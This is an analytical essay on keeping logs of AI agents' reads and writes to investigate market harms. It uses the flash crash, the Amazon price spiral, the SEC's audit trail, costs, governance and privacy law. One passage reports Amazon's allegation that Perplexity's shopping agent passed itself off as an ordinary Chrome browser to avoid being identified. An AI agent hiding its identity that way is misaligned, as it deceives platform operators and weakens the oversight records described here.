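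The programs' rules were decisive, rather than any single price change. Removing one change only set the spiral back by a round, but a limit in either program would have prevented the absurd price. Each seller's failure to set a limit was therefore a but-for cause. Replay does not show how to divide the blame between the sellers.

Events on Amazon partly confirmed this result. Both prices dropped on 19 April 2011 but soon began to climb again, because the reset had left the pricing rules in place.

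Language-model agents are harder to replay because the same model can respond differently to the same input. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) therefore reruns an agent from a chosen step many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. Suppose a seller's agent raises its price in 80 of 100 reruns when it reads a rival's new price, and in 20 of 100 when it reads the old one. The new price made the rise much more likely, but the agent might have raised its price anyway. So far, the method has passed tests only on artificial examples with known answers.

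A replay can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a test environment at 24 moments, then restored each state and continued with a fixed sequence of actions. Tools in the environment sometimes failed at random. Five restored copies of each moment always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 cases when it was 20%. The saved states had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

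An investigator should first replay the events unchanged and check that the result matches what happened. To replay an indirect interaction, the investigator would need the shared data from the operator and a working copy of each agent from its deployer, running the same version of the model. The operator's log could show what each agent read, but not how it would have responded to different input.

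### What a record can do without a verdict on cause

Supporters of operator records can reply that a log is useful even if it never proves but-for cause, because it can narrow the list of suspects. Kirilenko and colleagues count 15,422 traders in the E-mini on the day of the crash, in slides on their study. Waddell & Reed, the mutual fund company behind the large sale, had said in May that it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading at the time, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). But the exchange's records showed that its sale produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year. Investigators then knew whose program to examine, although the sale's size did not make it improper. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, described the sale as genuine hedging. CME also said that its own markets had worked properly, but an operator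 may have a reputation to defend.

Records can also refute false explanations. An early theory blamed the 2010 flash crash on a typing error in an order for Procter & Gamble shares. Timestamps ruled this out, because those shares fell significantly only after E-mini futures had dropped. Investigators needed only the order of events to reject the theory, and a log can establish that order far more easily than it can establish a cause.

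Regulators can use a record to change a market's rules before people agree on what went wrong. During the crash, Accenture's shares fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within minutes. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier. In June 2010, months before the final report, the SEC approved pauses in trading for individual shares whose prices moved too sharply. In November it approved a ban on the placeholder quotes, some as low as a cent, that had made such trades possible. Neither change depended on whether Waddell & Reed, Sarao or anyone else had caused the crash. The evidence for both changes came from prices and trades, which supports keeping a log of writes more than it supports keeping the much larger log of reads.

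Finally, a log can show that someone broke a rule, as in Sarao's conviction for spoofing. Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who will be accountable for what, so that accountability does not depend entirely on finding a decisive actor afterwards. For example, a marketplace could require every seller to set an upper price limit and hold the seller accountable for any price above it. In a case like the fly book, a log of writes would then be enough, because the operator would only need to show which seller had exceeded its limit.

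## What the record costs, who pays, and who should run it

Logging writes is usually cheap, because most systems handle far fewer writes than reads. An operator's costs depend mainly on how many reads it logs, how long it keeps them, and how much work it does to make them searchable.

### Storing every read

The figures below are illustrative, not measurements from a real marketplace. They assume 10,000 writes per second, 100 reads per write, 200 bytes per log entry, and storage at $20 per terabyte (a trillion bytes) per month.

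| | Writes | Reads |
|---|---|---|
| Entries per second | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| New data per day | 0.17 terabytes | 17 terabytes |
| New data per year | 63 terabytes | 6,300 terabytes |
| Monthly storage bill after one year | about $1,300 | about $126,000 |

A large marketplace could pay either storage bill, but collecting a million entries a second and making them searchable costs more. In 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, charged customers ten cents to log every 100,000 reads or writes of stored data. At that price, the marketplace would pay about $31.5 million a year to log its reads and $315,000 to log its writes. A company with its own logging system might pay much less than this retail price.

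The operator could save money by keeping only the reads that led to a write. Each time an account changed something, the marketplace would store the version numbers of what that account had read since its previous change. If agents read five items before each write, this would add about 0.86 terabytes a day, a twentieth of the full read log. In the bookseller example, it would keep both links between the sellers' prices and drop visits by shoppers who only looked.

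But this method would have failed in the depot example. Firm Z's agent wrote nothing to the depot's table before sending its lorries elsewhere, so the depot would have discarded the one read that explained the loss. It would also miss an agent that reads a price on one marketplace and changes its own price on another.

Alternatively, the operator could keep every read for a month and then delete any that nobody had asked it to preserve. Storing the roughly 520 terabytes it would hold at any time would cost about $10,400 a month. That would be enough for harms that people notice quickly. But a spiral like the fly book's takes about seven weeks to reach its peak, so by the time somebody noticed, the first few weeks of reads would be gone.

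### What databases and cloud services log by default

PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, keeps its crash-recovery log of writes only for a while before reusing the space. By default, it does not log users' queries. An administrator can turn on logging for every query, but the log then contains the text of each query, such as a request for a book's price, without the price returned or its version.

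PostgreSQL stores part of the information a reads-from link needs. A hidden column called xmin holds the number of the transaction that wrote each version of a row. A program that requests this column along with the price gets something close to the receipts that deployers could keep. The operator would still have to record which account ran each transaction before the database removed the old versions.

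On AWS, the standard activity log covers management actions, such as creating a storage area or changing who can use it. It records reads and writes of the stored data only if the customer turns on that feature and pays for it. Google Cloud always logs administrative changes, but most of its services log data access only if the customer enables it. Its BigQuery database is the main exception.

An investigator who arrives after an incident may find no record of reads because nobody had turned on read logging. A rule that only required operators to preserve existing logs would not change this.

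### Why an operator might keep a log anyway

Operators have business reasons to record some reads. A log of who opened which files can show what an intruder stole. A company that sells access to its data has to count its customers' requests so it can bill them. Records can settle a dispute with a seller who denies changing a price. Data on what shoppers looked at can help a marketplace decide what to promote.

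None of these uses requires the log that someone investigating indirect interactions would want. Billing needs the number of requests, and a marketing team can work with daily totals. A security team needs to know which account opened which file, but rarely which version of a price a program received. An operator acting in its own interest may therefore keep a lot of data about reads but lack the field that links them to writes.

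Much of the benefit of a good log goes to people other than the operator. Suppose a log costs an operator $1 million a year and saves it $400,000 in fraud and disputes, while saving sellers and buyers $2 million. The log is worth having, but the operator loses $600,000 a year by keeping it. It could recover the money from sellers if they valued the log enough to pay higher fees, but it cannot charge outsiders, such as a shopper who paid more on another site because an agent copied a price from the operator's platform. The case for a legal duty to keep logs is therefore strongest where the harm falls on people who are not the operator's customers.

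### Why an operator might prefer not to know

A log costs money to keep, and it can also become evidence against the operator. If a marketplace's own software had recommended the prices in a price spiral, the marketplace's records could show its role as clearly as the sellers'. An operator can easily avoid this problem by routinely deleting data after a short time, before anybody sues.

A log can also create duties. Under Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a company that stores information for its users is not liable for illegal content unless it knows about the content and fails to act promptly. An operator that finds a fraudulent listing in its logs can lose this protection if it leaves the listing up. Under Article 8, operators have no general duty to monitor what they store or look for illegal activity.

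Under Article 7 of the Act, a company does not lose the exemption merely because it investigates voluntarily and in good faith. Merely storing billions of reads is also unlikely to count as knowledge of what one of them reveals. But analysing the data still creates work and risk for the operator, so the exemption gives it some reason to keep a log without looking at it. A duty to record would not remove that reason. It would give investigators something to search after a harm, but the operator might not notice the harm any sooner.

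Finally, an operator willing to keep a full log may decline to be the only one that does, because users can leave for a competitor that records less. A rule that applies to all competing operators removes this worry, which is one of the main arguments for having a public authority require logging even if it does not hold the records.

### An operator that competes with its users

Good records give an operator commercial power over the firms whose activity it logs. In November 2020 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, accused Amazon of using private data about independent sellers to guide its own retail business. The data included the sellers' orders, their revenues and the number of visits to their offers, a count of reads. The Commission was concerned that Amazon could see which products were doing well before deciding what to stock and how to price it, while the sellers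 took the risk of testing them.

The case ended in December 2022 without a fine or a finding that Amazon had broken the law. Amazon disputed the accusation but made a binding promise not to use sellers' private data in its competing retail business. The promise runs for five years, to the end of 2027. The EU's Digital Markets Act now imposes a similar ban on the largest platforms, with no end date.

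A duty to log every read would add to the data that Amazon had to promise not to use. In the bookseller example, the operator could see from the log when seller A checks its rival's price and how quickly it responds. If the operator also sold books, it could time its own price changes for just after seller A's daily check. Any logging duty therefore needs a rule about who inside the company may look at the log, and some way for outsiders to check that the company follows the rule.

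### Outsiders who ask for access

Outsiders have struggled to get even public data from some operators. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give regulators the data they need to check compliance. The platforms must also give approved researchers data for studying risks to society, and let researchers use data that is already public on the site.

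In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. Its terms of service banned them from collecting the data automatically. The fine also covered X's paid "verified" badges and its poor database of advertisements, so only part of it was for restricting access. X challenged the decision in court.

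The dispute was over public posts. A log of which account read what, and when, is private and commercially valuable, so operators have more reason to resist handing it over. They also have better arguments for refusing, because disclosing the log would expose their users.

### Agents that do not want the operator to recognise them

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, have fought over whether a shopping agent must identify itself. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can log into a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that the agent presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, so that Amazon could not tell it from a person. Perplexity answered that the agent works for the customer and needs no more permission than the customer has.

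In March 2026 a federal judge in California provisionally ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agent out of Amazon accounts. An appeals court soon put the order on hold while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

Amazon's log would contain the agent's purchases under either company's rules, but under Perplexity's they would look like the customer's own. An investigator could find the account but would not know that software had made the purchases. This is a reason to require agents to identify themselves. But Amazon has its own shopping assistants, and once it can recognise a rival's agent, it can also block it. Deployers that expect to be blocked have a good reason to hide their agents, which makes the record worse for everyone. They are more likely to identify their agents honestly if the operator cannot use that information to exclude agents that behave properly.

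### What the Consolidated Audit Trail costs

The US stock and options markets have already been through a long argument about who pays for a shared record. The SEC estimated in 2016 that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The budgets since then have been much higher:

| Date | Annual figure | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Original estimate | $55.8 million |
| November 2024 | First budget for 2025 | over $248 million |
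| May 2025 | Revised budget for 2025 | about $228 million |
| November 2025 | Revised budget for 2025 | about $188 million |
| December 2025 | First budget for 2026 | about $156 million |
| March 2026 | Budget for 2026 | about $147 million |

The last figure comes from *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* by SIFMA, a trade association whose members include the brokers that pay much of the cost. The other figures are in the SEC's concept release.

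The unexpected growth in data drove the costs up. The 2016 estimate works out at $3.82 per million records, based on the 14.6 trillion records a year that the CAT's designers expected. Costs were still rising towards $250 million a year in May 2025, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC to Review Trade Data Collection* (2025), so the 154 trillion events of 2024 probably cost no more than the first 2025 budget, which works out at no more than about $1.61 per million. At the 2016 rate, the same data would have cost $588 million.

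The cost of handling a record more than halved, but volume grew so much that the total cost still rose. The number of reads AI agents make could grow just as unpredictably. At $1.61 per million records, the invented marketplace would pay about $51 million a year to log its reads and about $500,000 to log its writes. The comparison is rough, since the CAT also links records from different firms.

The sums are small relative to the size of the market. In a letter to the SEC, FINRA (2026) reports an average of about 112 million stock trades a day in 2025, worth $828 billion a day. If the whole final 2025 budget had been charged to stock trades alone, the charge would have been about two-thirds of a cent per trade, on an average trade of roughly $7,400. A marketplace for second-hand books has much less money per transaction to spend on records.

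The budgets also leave out what brokers spend preparing their reports. SIFMA complains that its members have to report to the CAT and still answer blue-sheet requests for much of the same information, although the CAT was supposed to replace the older system.

### What the exchanges and the SEC cut

Since December 2024 the processor has been able to save money by moving raw data to slower, cheaper storage after 15 days. Other savings came from the looser rules on linking, repairing and keeping data, which reduced the work required. In September 2025 the SEC also relaxed the requirements for an online search tool that regulators use.

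The CAT's budget fell by about 37% from the first 2025 version to the first 2026 version. Part of that saving could be offset by extra work for others, such as an exchange that has to find an options quote the CAT has deleted. SIFMA wants the SEC to cut costs further but warns against savings that only move costs to market participants.

In early 2026 the SEC also approved a cap on the CAT's spending. A cap would help any operator that can't predict how many reads it will get, but somebody has to decide in advance what to drop when the limit is reached. Otherwise the record could fail in the busiest week of the year, when investigators are most likely to need it.

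### Sharing the bill

The exchanges and FINRA paid to build the CAT and have spent years trying to recover the money from brokers. To keep them to a timetable, the SEC ruled in 2020 that missing any of four deadlines would reduce the amount they could recover. In September 2023, the SEC approved a fee model that divides the charge for each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or other body responsible for the market where the trade took place.

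The charge depends on the number of shares traded. PolicyRisk's *FINRA Makes Brokers Pay for Old Audit Trail Costs* describes a fee of $0.000002 per share for past costs, of which a broker on one side of the trade pays a third. For the 300 shares that ALFA's customer bought in the earlier example, ALFA would owe two hundredths of a cent. A separate fee covers current costs.

This formula is easy to apply, but it has little to do with what makes the CAT expensive. A market maker that changes a quote a thousand times without trading adds a thousand records and pays nothing for them. The original plan would have charged brokers partly by the number of messages they sent, which would have given them a reason to send fewer. It could also have discouraged them from keeping their prices up to date, and the plan itself warned against fees that harm market quality. An operator that charged AI agents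 for each read would face the same tradeoff, because the charge would discourage them from checking a page every second but would also make some of them act on old prices.

### The court ruling of July 2025

The American Securities Association, a brokers' trade group that has led opposition to the CAT, challenged the 2023 model in court. In July 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit set the SEC's approval aside. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), the court did not object to dividing the charge in three. It faulted the SEC on two other points:

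- The SEC had not explained why exchanges could pass their own third on to brokers, who might then end up paying everything.
- Its economic analysis had not taken the CAT's actual costs into account.

The court delayed the effect of its ruling because the CAT would otherwise have had no fair way to divide its costs. In November 2025 the company that runs the CAT told brokers to expect no more invoices until further notice, and it began paying its expenses from reserves built up from earlier fees. Citadel Securities, a large market maker, petitioned the SEC for limits on such reserves. The SEC replied that the exchanges had been allowed to use them, though it agreed to consider limits in future.

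The CAT company warned that its future was uncertain without a working fee model and that the exchanges might not lend it more money. On 16 March 2026 the SEC approved a similar model as a temporary measure. Exchanges may no longer create a fee that directly passes their share of the cost on to brokers, but they can still recover the money through their other fees if the SEC finds those reasonable. A FINRA filing (2026) sets out what brokers owe for May to December 2026.

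The temporary funding model expires after 31 March 2028, and the CAT may not bill brokers after that date. The American Securities Association and others challenged the new order in the same appeals court within days. By FINRA's count, eleven years have passed since the exchanges first proposed a way to fund the CAT, and it still has no permanent funding model.

### Twenty-eight owners with one vote each

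FINRA blames much of the trouble on the way the CAT's owners make decisions. By June 2026 there were 28 owners with one vote each, and important decisions, such as those on contracts and fees, required 19 votes. Four groups of exchanges under common ownership held 21 of the votes. Ten votes are enough to block a decision, and FINRA says as few as two groups can do it. FINRA has one vote, though it oversees off-exchange trading, which is more than 40% of all share trading.

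SIFMA makes a different complaint, about who pays for decisions. Brokers pay most of the bill and have no vote. The SEC sets many of the requirements and is one of the main users of the data, but the money does not come out of its budget, so it can ask for another field or a faster deadline without cutting its other spending. FINRA agrees that many of the costs come from the SEC's choices and argues that the SEC should have to weigh those costs.

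SIFMA and FINRA both have a stake in the outcome. SIFMA's members would stop paying the CAT's fees directly. A FINRA subsidiary runs the processor, and FINRA wants the SEC to compensate the exchanges and itself for loans they made to build the system. But their account of the incentives follows from who decides and who pays, so accepting it does not require trusting either organisation.

### The SEC's proposal to take over

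On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to run the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) itself. The proposal would repeal Rule 613, which requires the exchanges and FINRA to operate the system together. According to Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, a new Rule 17a-26 would have exchanges and brokers report substantially the same information as now, but directly to the SEC or to a body it appoints. Congress would fund the CAT through the SEC's annual budget.

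The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the change would make the CAT "accountable in its governance and disciplined in its costs". Randall also reports that the proposal would cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million. The budget had already fallen by about that much, from over $248 million to $147 million, so these may be savings already made. Cutting another $100 million would leave the CAT with less than the 2016 estimate to handle more than ten times the data.

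Investors would probably go on paying, but by a more established route. By law, the SEC recovers its congressional appropriation by collecting transaction fees, known as Section 31 fees, from the exchanges and FINRA. The exchanges charge their members, who charge their customers. However, a different body would decide how much to spend.

According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the proposal also keeps the 50-millisecond tolerance for most clocks. A public owner would therefore be no better able to tell which of two nearly simultaneous orders came first.

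### Supporters and doubters

SIFMA supports the proposal, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), and the American Securities Association also welcomed it. Earlier in the year, Citadel, FINRA and the exchange companies Nasdaq, Cboe and MEMX had backed funding the CAT through Congress. Brokers, exchanges and their regulator rarely agree about the CAT, though each would be shifting a cost or a burden to someone else.

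FINRA's letter makes the fullest case for a public record-keeper. The SEC has authority over every exchange and broker. FINRA and the exchanges can only direct their own members, and a trade can pass through any of 29 exchanges, roughly 40 alternative trading systems or hundreds of brokers. The SEC also has no trading business to protect, and could settle a technical question without a vote among competitors. If it had to fund the CAT from its own budget, it would have to ask whether each requirement was worth the money.

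Better Markets, a non-profit group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, also wants the SEC in charge. In NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026), its securities policy director, Benjamin Schiffrin, urges the agency to secure the money first. According to the proposal itself, uncertainty over appropriations could disrupt the CAT's funding, and in a year when Congress provides too little, the CAT may have to compete with the SEC's other programmes for money. Section 31 fees do not remove this risk, because the SEC can spend only what Congress approves.

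Regulators see even the raw CAT data only on the second morning after a trade, so Schiffrin's claim that the CAT lets the SEC watch the whole market in real time overstates what anyone would lose. But an interruption of a few months could leave a permanent gap in the record if firms stopped reporting.

The timetable leaves little room for delay. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and the SEC has set no date for a final rule. In an August letter, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, Atkins (2026) expected the transition to last until late 2027. The CAT's power to bill brokers ends a few months after that. If the rule or the appropriation arrives late, the SEC will have to extend a fee model that opponents are already challenging in court.

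The exchanges use the CAT to supervise their own markets, and Nasdaq and Cboe want every exchange to have equal access. In its concept release, the SEC asked whether for-profit companies should get that access for free. If they do, they will have the same reason the SEC has now to ask for more data, which is that someone else pays for it.

### What each arrangement rewards

The same questions about who decides and who pays apply to a log of AI agents' reads and writes:

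| Arrangement | Who decides what to record | Who pays first | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators choose for themselves | Each operator | Each operator | They keep what helps their business and drop most reads |
| Operators keep what the law requires | Regulator | Each operator | Records meet the minimum and are hard to combine |
| Operators run a joint system, as with the CAT | Regulator and operators' votes | Operators and their customers | The regulator asks for too much, and those who pay resist |
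| A public authority runs the system | Authority, within its budget | Fee payers or taxpayers | The record shrinks when money is short |

The second arrangement resembles the European rules for trading venues. The regulator there does not pay for storage, so it too can ask for data that is not worth the cost of storing. But it has to combine the records itself, which gives it some reason to insist on a common format. A regulator could also pay operators a set price for each search, to discourage requests it does not need, though too high a price would also discourage necessary searches and so protect operators from scrutiny.

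The SEC could take over the CAT because most of the necessary institutions already exist. Exchanges and brokers already have to register with it and keep records, and an order to buy 500 shares has much the same fields everywhere. No agency has comparable authority over marketplaces, code repositories, shared documents and company databases, and a write means something different in each. Before a public authority could collect their records in one place, a legislature would have to decide which operators to cover, and somebody would have to define a common format for a price, a line of code and a hotel booking.

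A public authority could do a smaller job much sooner. It could require certain operators to assign version numbers, record who wrote each version and keep the log themselves for a set time. At the volumes in the earlier illustration, this would cost a marketplace about a hundredth as much as logging every read. Operators would also not have to send 17 terabytes a day to a government database for an investigation that might never happen.

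## Privacy, secrecy and the case against a comprehensive record

Privacy is a reason, besides cost, to leave reads unrecorded. A full log covers everyone who uses a system so that investigators can examine the few whose agents caused harm. At a million reads a second, the invented marketplace would store about 86 billion reads a day, and an investigator would need two of them to explain one round of the booksellers' spiral.

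The rest would still be worth stealing. Moltbook's exposed database shows that an operator can fail to protect the data it holds. After a leak, people can't change their viewing history the way they can change a password.

People can also find new uses for a log. If a marketplace keeps records to explain price spirals, a divorce lawyer might later seek them, or the marketplace's own sales department might use them. Rules can forbid this, but a new government or owner can change the rules while the old data still exists.

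A log of reads also reveals what people and firms are considering before they act, which a log of writes does not. A seller who posts a price wants other people to see it, but someone who looks up a disease or a job vacancy has often told nobody and may never act on it.

Opponents can also question the benefit, since investigators with excellent records of the Treasury market in October 2014 still could not identify a cause. Existing records may also be enough. In a comment for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Michel and Kruse (2026) urge the SEC to eliminate the CAT because regulators reconstructed the 2010 flash crash without it. But that reconstruction took months and relied on the Chicago exchange's complete record of its own trading. The example is better evidence against a central database than against record-keeping by operators.

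### A right to read anonymously

The legal scholar Julie Cohen defended unrecorded reading in *A Right to Read Anonymously* (1996). Publishers were then planning software that would control access to digital works and could report who read what, and legislators were considering a ban on tampering with it. Cohen argued that people form their opinions partly by reading, so freedom of speech depends on freedom to read. She also argued that readers who know someone is watching will avoid unpopular or embarrassing material. She concluded that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech should cover anonymous reading too.

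One precedent was *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. They could read the material only if they identified themselves as wanting it.

Some evidence suggests that readers behave as Cohen expected. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell significantly after news of US internet surveillance broke in June 2013. The timing is consistent with surveillance deterring readers, but Penney could not observe why any particular reader stayed away.

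Cohen's argument applies fully when an agent does the reading, because the freedom of thought at stake is that of the person who gave it the task. Suppose someone asks an agent whether a lump in the neck could be cancer. The agent might open forty medical pages in a minute and then look for appointments at nearby clinics. A log of those reads would reveal the question almost as clearly as the request itself, so a person who knew about the log would have the same reason to hold back as someone whose own reading was logged.

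A log of what an agent reads can also give a false impression of its user. If the agent opens an extremist website because a search result led there, the log may suggest an interest the user never had.

The argument is much weaker for seller A's pricing program, which checks a rival's price every morning, because nobody's opinions depend on those checks going unobserved. The seller may want to keep its methods secret, but a legislature can more easily weigh that commercial interest against the harm that logging might help explain. However, an operator often cannot tell which kind of agent is reading.

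### How reads reveal a buyer's limit

Commercial secrecy still matters, because knowing what a firm reads can be worth money to the people it deals with. In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer's agent buys 1,000 components a month from an online supplier. It checks the price every hour and buys as soon as it is low enough.

| Time | Price the agent read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 10:00 | $49.00 | No purchase |
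| 3 March, 11:00 | $48.40 | No purchase |
| 3 March, 12:00 | $48.00 | Bought 1,000 |
| 7 April, 10:00 | $48.90 | No purchase |
| 7 April, 11:00 | $48.20 | No purchase |
| 7 April, 12:00 | $47.50 | Bought 1,000 |

From the sales alone, the supplier knows only that this customer will pay $48.00. With the reads, it can also see that the agent turned down $48.20, so the agent's limit is probably between those two prices. The supplier might have been willing to go down to $45 in May. If it stops at $48 instead, the manufacturer pays $3,000 more for the month's order.

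On a stock exchange, a fund's agent might study the offers for a company's shares for an hour before starting a large purchase. Anyone who could see those reads in real time could buy the shares first and sell them to the fund at a higher price. The CAT does not create this particular danger, because it does not record traders' reads.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A dispute over ChatGPT in 2025 showed how easily a court can reach stored records. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and argued that conversations the company was deleting might contain evidence. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. On 13 May a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve all output it would otherwise delete. The order excluded some business customers but covered ordinary users,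 even though they had no part in the lawsuit.

OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended in late September, but it had to keep what it had already saved. In November the magistrate judge ordered it to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

The publishers' request was understandable, because deletion could have destroyed evidence they needed. Investigators and many other litigants would want an operator's log of reads for the same reason. An operator that promises to use its log only to explain harms cannot bind a court to that promise.

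### How the CAT gave up customers' names

The plan for the CAT originally required brokers to report customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC removed these requirements in three steps:

| Date | What brokers no longer had to report | Whose data |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Social security and taxpayer numbers, full dates of birth, account numbers | Individuals |
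| February 2025 | Names, addresses, years of birth | Individuals with a US social security or taxpayer number |
| January 2026 | Names, addresses, years of birth, employer identification numbers | All customers, including foreigners and companies |

The first two steps were exemptions from the plan, and many brokers went on reporting names after the second. The third changed the plan itself. The system will stop accepting the data, and the exchanges must delete or block access to what they already hold. The SEC explains in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) that criminals have become more sophisticated and that regulators can get names from brokers when they need them. In its view, the benefit of storing the names no longer justified the risk.

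The CAT keeps its account and customer codes. A regulator that wants a customer's name looks up the account codes behind the customer code and asks one of the brokers for the name. According to the SEC, firms have ten business days to answer a blue-sheet request. The exchanges said the extra time would rarely matter. The SEC's staff found that the extra time could be substantial but generally did not delay investigations much.

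Removing names from the record hinders regulators more when they start with a name. If a member of the public reports that a particular person is trading on inside information, a regulator can no longer search for that person's trades by name. It can still search by social security number if it has one. Otherwise it may have to send what the SEC calls a "scattershot" request to many brokers, most of which have never dealt with the person, and it may decide that this is impractical.

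The change could also send more personal data through the older blue sheet system. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, pointed out to the SEC that blue sheets contain social security numbers in plain text but lack the CAT's account and customer codes. The Forum wants a new system in which a regulator would send a broker an account code and get back only the customer's details. The SEC has encouraged the idea, and in March 2026 FINRA was considering how to build such a system.

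Better Markets opposed the removal, arguing that the SEC would find wrongdoers more slowly and that thieves could still steal the same details from banks and brokers. The SEC replied that the exchanges can at least remove the risk they create themselves.

### Objections to the record that remains

Some critics think removing the names is not enough. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce welcomes the change in her April 2026 *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*, but objects to the premise that the government may watch every investor's trades "without suspicion of wrongdoing". She trusts the agency's current staff, but fears that someone at the SEC or an exchange could one day take the steps needed to identify a trader and use the data against a personal or political enemy. She asks whether a system without a central database would protect people better.

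SIFMA raised a related concern that once a regulator has a good reason to learn who is behind a customer code, it can follow all of that person's trading, including trades unrelated to the original inquiry. The SEC answers that the CAT's access rules and its logs of who searches the data are designed to prevent improper use. In this case, logging who reads the data protects the people whose trades are in it.

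In *Davidson v. Atkins*, a lawsuit that began in 2024, two investors and the National Center for Public Policy Research are asking a federal court in Texas to shut the CAT down. According to *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026), a press release from their lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance, they argue that the CAT seizes private financial data without due process, contrary to the Fourth and Fifth Amendments, and that it violates the First Amendment by making people disclose decisions about investing and donating shares. The SEC (2024) argued that the plaintiffs had sued in the wrong court, twelve years too late and without showing an injury, and that existing law gave it ample authority to create the CAT.

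The case has moved slowly. According to Law360's *Davidson et al v. Atkins et al*, the court refused in October 2024 to block the data collection while the case was pending. In July 2025 it paused the case until January 2026 while the SEC reviewed the CAT, but brokers had to keep reporting, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action, But Reporting Must Continue* (2025). The court later extended the pause to 15 July 2026. The SEC then asked for another six months, and the plaintiffs objected on 22 July. By then the court had not ruled on whether the CAT is constitutional.

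The SEC's November 2026 proposal to run the CAT itself would not resolve the plaintiffs' complaint, because brokers would still have to report much the same data.

The plaintiffs also rely on *Chatrie v. United States*, a June 2026 Supreme Court decision. Police had obtained phone location data from Google with a geofence warrant, which is used to identify the devices that were in an area at a certain time. The Court held that obtaining the data was a search under the Fourth Amendment because people reasonably expect their phone's location to be private, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. An earlier case had protected days or months of location data, while *Chatrie* concerned only a few hours (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*,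 2026).

The Court's holding is narrower than the ban on indiscriminate digital surveillance that the New Civil Liberties Alliance describes. The Court left it to lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid, and the case concerned location data, not financial records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court had held that customers have no such expectation of privacy in their bank's records. A list of trades resembles a bank statement, but a log of everything a person's agent reads would reveal private life much as location data does. An operator's log of reads could therefore get more constitutional protection than the CAT.

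### European limits on compulsory retention

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a 2006 EU directive that required a similar kind of record. The directive made telephone and internet companies keep data on everyone's communications for between six months and two years. The data covered who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but objected that the directive covered people with no connection to crime, set no adequate limits on access and did not do enough to prevent abuse.

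Some countries kept similar national laws. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court ruled that EU law does not allow a country to require general and indiscriminate retention of this data to fight crime. A country could require targeted retention to fight serious crime, limited to what was strictly necessary. A court or independent body would normally have to approve access to the data in advance.

Later decisions added exceptions. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court allowed general retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. It also allowed countries to require companies to keep the internet addresses from which people connect and, once an investigation begins, to order a company to preserve data it already has. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court rejected a German law that limited retention to four weeks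 for location data and ten weeks for other data, reasoning that even a short period of such data can reveal a great deal about someone's private life.

In 2024 the full Court let a French agency obtain the names behind internet addresses in copyright cases. One condition was that companies store the addresses strictly apart from other data, so that nobody can combine them into a detailed picture of a person's life. In 2025 the European Commission consulted the public on a possible new EU-wide retention law.

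These decisions concerned communications companies, so they do not directly settle what a marketplace may have to record. But they rest on rights to privacy and data protection that also apply to other EU laws. A law requiring every website to log every visitor's reads would face much the same objections as the 2006 directive. A duty to log writes to a marketplace's prices would be easier to defend because it would cover far fewer people and reveal less about their private lives.

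### Separating names from activity

Supporters of operator records can reply that a well-designed log need not expose anybody. For example, the log can identify parties by pseudonyms while a separate body keeps the key that links them to names. A thief who steals only the log gets no names, and an employee cannot look up a neighbour without going through that body. Investigators can still follow one party's reads and writes, but they have to wait for a name, as they do with the CAT.

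The code has to be hard to reverse. A broker creates the CAT's interim code by applying a *hash* to a customer's social security number, a calculation that turns any input into a fixed-length fingerprint. The Financial Information Forum warned that there are only a billion possible numbers. Anyone who obtained the interim codes could quickly hash every possible number on a modern computer and look for matches. The SEC accepted the exchanges' answer that they keep the codes in an isolated database that very few staff can enter, and that the CAT needs the codes to recognise returning customers.

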